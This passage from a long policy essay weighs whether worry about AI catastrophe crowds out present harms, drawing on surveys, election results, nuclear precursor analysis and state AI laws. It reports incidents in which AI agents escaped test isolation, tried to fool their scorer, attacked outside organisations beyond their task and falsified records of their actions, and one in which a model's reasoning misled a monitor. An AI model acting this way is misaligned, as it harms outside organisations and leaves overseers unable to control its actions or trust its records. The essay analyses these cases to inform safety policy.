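| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
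| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible without consistently reducing concern about immediate ones. The exception was Study 2, where concern about immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing significance. Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category, did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely.

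*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the study shows that the distraction claim is false. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The researchers recruited participants from a survey platform and balanced them for gender and ideology, but did not draw a random sample of the population. Because participants rated each risk on a separate scale, they could call all of them serious, whereas a legislature with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

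### Money, staff and laws

Public concern does not by itself give a regulator more inspectors. Suppose a regulator has 30 inspectors, all working on fraud and discrimination. Alarm about catastrophe persuades the legislature to pay for 30 more, and the regulator assigns 24 of them to dangerous capabilities. The share working on present harms falls from 100% to 60%, but their number rises from 30 to 36. If the legislature instead funds no new inspectors and the regulator moves six of the original 30 to dangerous capabilities, the share is 80%, but only 24 inspectors still work on present harms. The distraction argument is about the second case, but figures on shares of attention don't show which case has occurred.

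Lawmaking so far gives the argument little support. The many AI laws that US states passed in 2025 dealt with present harms as well as rogue AI. Different officials often handle the two kinds of danger, so work on one may not take people away from the other. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, while a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

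The evidence on funding is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis that found AI ethics organisations continued to win grants after the warnings of 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows how much the ethics organisations would have received without the warnings.

The imbalance is large in electoral politics. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes six groups that shape US AI policy and reports $72.3 million of midterm spending by AI-focused super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Safety advocates and populists spent $44.4 million of it, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. The AI ethics faction was not among the heavy spenders. This is a disadvantage for people who put present harms first, but it doesn't prove that money spent on catastrophic risks was diverted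 from present harms. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given nothing to a campaign against discrimination.

The critics' best evidence comes from international agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, which they mapped onto individuals, society and the natural world. They argued that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process had concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe and neglected issues such as discrimination, exploited labour and the use of natural resources. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk did concern misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth concerned effects on society.

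Swoboda and colleagues defended the summit by comparing it to climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That is reasonable for a single meeting, but the summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright. Some attention therefore seems likely to have shifted away from present harms in international expert work, though such a shift is hard to find in US legislation. Figures on how agencies divide their staff would be better evidence.

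### Which messages win support

Some campaigners who fear catastrophe have concluded that they should talk about other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. They therefore saw each message about three times and, unlike participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, couldn't rate everything highly.

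Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the power of concrete, familiar dangers. That explanation fits the results better than a simple contrast between present and future, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while participants more often rejected messages about inequality and mental health, which are present harms. (One unpopular message accounted for much of the poor result on mental health.) A campaign about catastrophe might therefore do better by describing an engineered pathogen than by warning of extinction.

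The survey measured what people thought would motivate them, but they may not act on it. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also want public pressure for rules on catastrophic risks, so they are testing a strategy they hope will work.

They call the hoped-for effect "spillover". Their example is suicides linked to chatbots. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Public anger over such a case could lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability, all of which might later help against catastrophe. They admit that it could also lead only to age limits for chatbots. Their precedent is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about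 air quality, wildlife and energy, but they offer it as an analogy, not a prediction.

### The 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 came close to testing this strategy. Ynet, drawing on a Politico investigation, reports that safety campaigners turned the fear of extinction into everyday issues such as jobs, children's safety and, above all, data centres, the large buildings that house AI companies' computers. No Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this campaign. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

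Two polls gave very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters in the US midterms. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the other, by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The figures could both be right if many voters cared about AI but cared more about something else, and more people in the first poll cited government corruption or the cost of living than cited AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided the election outside some local contests, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

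It is easy to read too much into some of the other evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. That means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions on data centres were in Ohio, and that some dealt only with approvals or zoning.

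Voters did want something done about AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Fear of catastrophe also came up. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to accuse technology leaders of digging bunkers while building something that "risks human extinction" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

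### Borrowed support

Concern about present harms can probably win votes for a law on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't determine what the law should contain. A county that refuses a data centre protects its residents from noise and higher electricity bills, but doesn't find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The company may also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

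Campaigning on both issues together could even make safety rules harder to pass, because it might turn AI safety from a fairly bipartisan issue into a partisan one. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while their views on AI safety were close. But the division over data centres may be mostly among politicians. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same panel that areas which voted to restrict data centres showed little difference between Democratic and Republican voters.

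Campaigners also have to decide how much to ask for while the public is paying attention. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, said he understood the idea of "starting with kids" but thought there was too little time for a gradual approach. He wanted product liability and a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before release. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. If they are right, a child-safety law alone would not address existential risk, and legislators who passed one might think they had already dealt with AI.

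People who put present harms first have another reason for caution, because a coalition that chooses its issues by popularity will talk about jobs and children. Inequality did badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, although it is close to the centre of DAIR's complaint. A campaign built on present harms could neglect the underpaid workers who filter models' outputs as much as the summits did.

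## What present incidents show about future catastrophes

A small harm is evidence of a later catastrophe only if it is more likely to happen in a world heading for that catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that later AI systems will be hard to control, and then an AI agent breaks out of a test. They judge that such an incident had a 60% chance of happening if later systems will be hard to control, and a 30% chance if they won't be. Out of 100 worlds that fit these beliefs, the incident happens in 6 of the 10 where later systems are hard to control and in 27 of the other 90. Later systems are therefore hard to control in 6 of the 33 worlds with the incident, so this person should raise their estimate from 10% to about 18%.

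Now suppose the news is about a hiring tool that marks down women. A company can train such a tool on biased records whether or not later systems will be controllable, so this person gives such news a probability of 0.8 either way. The news appears in 8 of the 10 worlds with a control problem and in 72 of the other 90, so the estimated chance of a control problem is 8 out of 80, which is still 10%. The tool may nevertheless be a very good reason to act against discrimination.

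The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how shocking the incident is. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about that ratio. Someone who thinks careless testing would produce break-outs almost as often even if the systems were controllable might use 0.6 and 0.5, and get about 12%. A second incident with the original ratio would raise the 18% to about 31%, but only if it had an independent cause. Two agents that escape through the same badly configured test are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

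The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about four years have passed without an AI disaster that killed large numbers of people. If the annual chance of such a disaster were a constant p, the probability of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 53%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only annual chances above about 53%. A 10% annual chance would produce four years without a disaster about 66% of the time. Ruling out even a 1% annual chance would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout, which is hardly plausible while companies keep releasing more capable models.

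### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Industries with few disasters have to learn from events that stop short of one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this systematically since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The disaster it worries about is damage to a reactor's core. For each event, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

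1. Power plants report failures of safety equipment and other listed events, as the law requires.
2. Reviewers at a national laboratory discard the reports that meet none of their criteria for a possible precursor, which is about 85% of them.
3. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, which maps the sequences of failures that end in core damage, and change it to match what happened.
4. If there was an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the model gives the probability that it would have ended in core damage. If equipment was merely broken, the model gives the amount by which the fault raised that probability while it lasted.
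5. A score of at least 1 in a million makes the event a precursor. A score of at least 1 in 1,000 makes it a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

In an invented case, a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. The other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the operators have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. The event scores 1 in 1,000, even if the generator works. With both generators available, and failing independently, the score would have been 1 in 50,000. The highest-scoring real event since 2000 was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where the head of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and parts of the emergency cooling might not have worked. The NRC put the score at 6 in 1,000, although no accident followed.

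Most incidents at nuclear plants add little to the risk of a serious accident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of that risk. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the NRC identified 10 accident precursors. Over the previous decade it found 74, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

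AI lacks most of what makes accident precursor analysis work for nuclear power. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, stresses that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rely on mandatory reports and had permanent inspectors at every plant, so operators almost always complied. The commission also knew how reactors work, whereas nobody reliably knows which sequences of events lead to a loss of control over AI. But the earliest nuclear models were crude too. They covered only four kinds of initiating event and treated very different plants as alike, yet they helped analysts pick out 169 precursors from about 19,400 reports. A rough model of AI accidents might be useful for the same reason, even if its probabilities were little better than guesses.

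### Accident triangles

In the 1930s, Heinrich proposed that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a major one (Safety+Health, *Examining the foundation*). Many safety managers took this ratio, drawn as a triangle with the minor accidents at the bottom, to mean that fewer small accidents would lead to fewer deaths. By the same logic, reducing deepfakes and chatbot errors would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

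Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates the triangle's claim that serious injuries are rarer than minor ones from its claim that reducing minor injuries reduces serious ones in proportion. The first is easy to accept, but the second can fail, because a factory can prevent many cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. The Safety Mag reports that Krause found minor injuries had fallen steadily over about ten years while the number of serious injuries and deaths had not changed.

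Marriott's *Triangular fallacy* goes further, arguing that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, so effort spent on the minor ones takes attention away from the greatest dangers. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the NRC's precursors are small events with causal links to major accidents. A Campbell Institute paper, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, makes the more useful claim that near misses that could have killed someone are a slice of the triangle with different root causes from the rest. An analyst of AI incidents should therefore look for that slice, and not expect the total number of entries in an incident database to predict a catastrophe.

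### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is probably the best candidate so far for a precursor to a loss of control. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

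Many of these agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents' methods are more worrying than their motive. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

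An analyst treating this incident as the NRC would might ask which steps towards a catastrophe had already happened and which safeguards were left. The agents had got past their isolation, coordinated in large numbers, attacked an outside organisation and tampered with records their overseers would need. But the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and they were seeking a passing score. A catastrophe would probably need agents that kept going when their developer tried to stop them, and the incident is weak evidence about whether these agents would have.

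Nobody can yet quantify the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These questions are close to the NRC's, and investigators can partly answer them by rerunning the same models under different conditions.

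METR's evidence has limits. Its investigation mostly covered a single week and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Because the transcripts were long and numerous, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR reports that, except where noted, this left out nothing important to its conclusions. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. The facts support calling it a warning, though whether it was the last is a guess.

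### Poor security or misaligned models?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, by contrast, treats the break-in as mainly a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the outcome still depends on the same basic security practices as it has for thirty years. On this reading, OpenAI put capable hacking software in a weak enclosure, and the remedy is a stronger one. The Breakthrough Journal essay gives a similar explanation, citing impossible tasks and switched-off safeguards.

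Anthropic at first took much the same view of its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched the records of about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation.

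By September Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January 2026, and changed its explanation of the incidents. Its researchers had rerun parts of the first three with altered evidence to see whether the models' stated beliefs explained their actions. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had stopped by itself during the real incident continued in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognised as real, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

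The security explanation is still partly right. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and it found no sign that the models coordinated, hid what they did or had goals beyond the task. But a configuration mistake cannot explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

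The NRC would count both explanations. Its analysts include every fault present at the time, whether a broken pump or a human error, because accidents often require several faults. Poor containment explains how the models reached real systems, and misalignment helps explain what they did there. Someone who expects laboratories to contain their agents much better from now on can reasonably make a smaller adjustment than the one from 10% to 18%. Anthropic's four incidents are also not four independent warnings, because the same outside partner built all the tests.

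Anthropic's later experiments give some reason for optimism. In a simulated test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This drop is evidence against the assumption behind Amodei's forecast, that capability will grow while misalignment stays roughly constant. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

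These incidents are public because companies looked for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search had missed the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it cannot show how often other developers' agents have made similar intrusions.

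### Attacks by people, and a laboratory trial

Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use AI in cyber operations. This shows that attackers are willing to adopt these tools, which matters when estimating the risk of a large attack on a power grid or a hospital system. It does not show that they could carry out such an attack, because stealing passwords may have little in common with shutting down a grid. These incidents are also poor evidence about the risk of people losing control of AI, because people are directing the attacks.

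For biological weapons, researchers can run an experiment instead of waiting for an incident. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

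This is useful evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily turn a novice into a virologist. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task where enough people succeeded to check. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore about 64% if AI doubled the odds, compared with 95% if it made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their confidence in the doubling from 50% to about 40%.

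Some details suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. This range makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect on novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for frontier models, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

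AI seems to help novices much more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another February 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). High scores on computer-based tasks are therefore weak evidence that a novice could make a weapon. Trained biologists might benefit more because they could better spot the models' mistakes, but Hong and colleagues' trial excluded people with substantial laboratory experience.

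### What 272 experts expected

Incidents and experiments cover only some of the dangers, so researchers also ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people rate anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

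Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming no new AI-specific precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity.

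| Risk | No new precautions (95% interval) | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the average, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely. Their overall ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases provide some guidance.

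These percentages are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the risks tended to occur together, it could be little more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high. A financial loss can also count as catastrophic even if nobody dies, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance of a million deaths.

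The sample probably overrepresented people who were already concerned, since participants could nominate themselves and rated risks in their own specialities. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used far stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show which estimate is right. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, and at that rate there would be an 82% chance of four years passing without one.

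The ratings are most useful as starting figures, like the 10% in the example about control. They are expert opinions from before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot replace the evidence from 2026. Someone who starts from them still has to decide how much more likely the break-in was if the danger is real than if it is not.

### Which present harms bear on a catastrophe

Whether a present harm is evidence of a future catastrophe depends on the type of catastrophe. The table lists the main cases, with a judgement of how much each should change an estimate of the risk.

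| Present harm or finding | Catastrophe it bears on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into outside systems without instructions to do so | Loss of control | Fairly strong, because several steps of a possible path occurred |
| Criminals using AI for cyberattacks | A large attack on infrastructure | Moderate on attackers' willingness, weak on their ability |
| AI help for novices in a laboratory | A biological weapon | Weak so far, with a small and uncertain effect |
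| Chatbots that injure users despite their safety training | Loss of control | Weak, because the developer can usually correct or withdraw the product |
| Voice-cloning fraud and sexual deepfakes | Neither loss of control nor weapons | Almost none, because the software does what a person asks |
| Biased hiring or lending tools | Neither loss of control nor weapons | Almost none, because the bias is about equally likely either way |

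Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's account of a catastrophe that builds up slowly would sort the incidents differently. They would put deepfakes and fraud that destroy trust in information near the top, as early parts of the disaster. The experts' 12.8% for false information suggests that many of them take some such path seriously, but nobody has yet observed its later steps.

A biased hiring tool can also be evidence about institutions, though not about whether later systems will be controllable. If a regulator fails for years to notice that a common product discriminates against women, that is a reason to doubt the same regulator would notice a dangerous model in time.

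## Which rules serve both purposes

If complementarity is right, many rules that protect present victims should also help prevent a catastrophe. By December 2026, governments had passed enough AI laws to test this prediction rule by rule. Most serve only one of the two purposes, although small changes would let some serve both.

The European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risks, but through separate duties. One set applies to high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Suppliers of such software must check their training data for bias, keep records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. Another set applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the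 risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, but not the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Europeans will therefore get the rules on biased hiring tools more than two years after the rules on frontier models. The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, so the delay does little to support the view that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms.

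American states use separate statutes for catastrophic risks and present harms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. All three cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California deals with present harms in other laws. SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State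 AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains.

The main federal proposal on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Law | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, lending and similar decisions | Starts December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
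| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Registration starts January 2027, safety plans and audits January 2028 |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots and children | Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 |
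| California SB 947 | Automated discipline and dismissal | Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | In committee, while Trahan rewrites it |

### Seven rules compared

The next table shows what each kind of rule can do for present victims and against catastrophe, and its main weakness.

| Rule | Present harm | Catastrophic risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
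| Incident reporting | Injuries to chatbot users, intrusions by agents | Loss of control | Misses near misses if only injuries count |
| Published safety plans | Danger to children, if the plan has to cover it | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | The company sets its own standard |
| Outside audits | Unsafe chatbots, biased software | Poor safeguards and containment | Few qualified auditors, and they depend on the companies |
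| Liability | Deception, injury, intrusions | Disasters small enough for the company to pay for | Usually comes after the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealed dangers in products | Concealed dangers in laboratories | Protects too few people |
| Government testing | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Limits on particular uses | Unfair dismissal, sexual deepfakes | Failures of critical infrastructure | Each limit covers one use |

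Incident reporting is probably the easiest rule to use for both purposes. A company notices that something has gone wrong, decides whether the event meets a legal definition, and, if it does, tells a public office by a deadline. The office and the form can be the same for a teenager's suicide as for a runaway AI agent, so whether the rule serves both purposes depends mostly on the definition. The EU's broad definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, which cover discrimination. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that California's definition is much narrower. Under SB 53, a company would probably not have to report that its chatbot had encouraged a user's suicide, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it.

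The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but even the shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

### Plans and audits

SB 53 turns a large developer's safety promises into legal duties. The developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what a plan must contain. A company that promises less therefore has fewer duties to violate.

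An official who can set minimum contents would reduce this problem. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements.

The plans in the frontier laws cover only catastrophic risks. SB 1119 requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks to children every year, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). A company that builds a frontier model and runs a companion chatbot on it will need both the plan and the assessment. It can use the same compliance staff and perhaps the same template, but evidence about how a model talks to a lonely 14-year-old won't help it judge whether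 the model can assist with a weapon.

Audit rules also serve both purposes only in part. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, a framework for independent assessment of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law is limited to frontier models, so the registry could list a firm that tests hiring software beside one that tests for dangerous biological knowledge. The registry, the independence standards and the power to remove bad auditors are useful for both purposes, but most of the auditors' skills are useful for only one. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

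Illinois will require frontier audits from 2028. The auditor will examine the company's internal controls and check whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own plan. A company could pass with a weak plan that it followed carefully. The FRONTIER Act would add a stricter check for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), each would need a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a better test, but it requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor have shown how unreliable such estimates are.

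Auditors also need the companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, an expert panel Newsom had convened suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. This seems sensible for chatbot audits too, since a firm paid to check child safety has the same reason to be lenient.

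### Lawsuits, whistleblowers and public testing

Liability is the most general of the seven. A victim or a state sues after something has gone wrong, and a court decides whether existing law covers it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. None of these requires the legislature to have foreseen chatbots, and a court could apply some of them to a runaway agent. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can lose only what it owns. It also depends on evidence, most of which the company holds, so a lawsuit is easier to win where another law has required the company to keep records.

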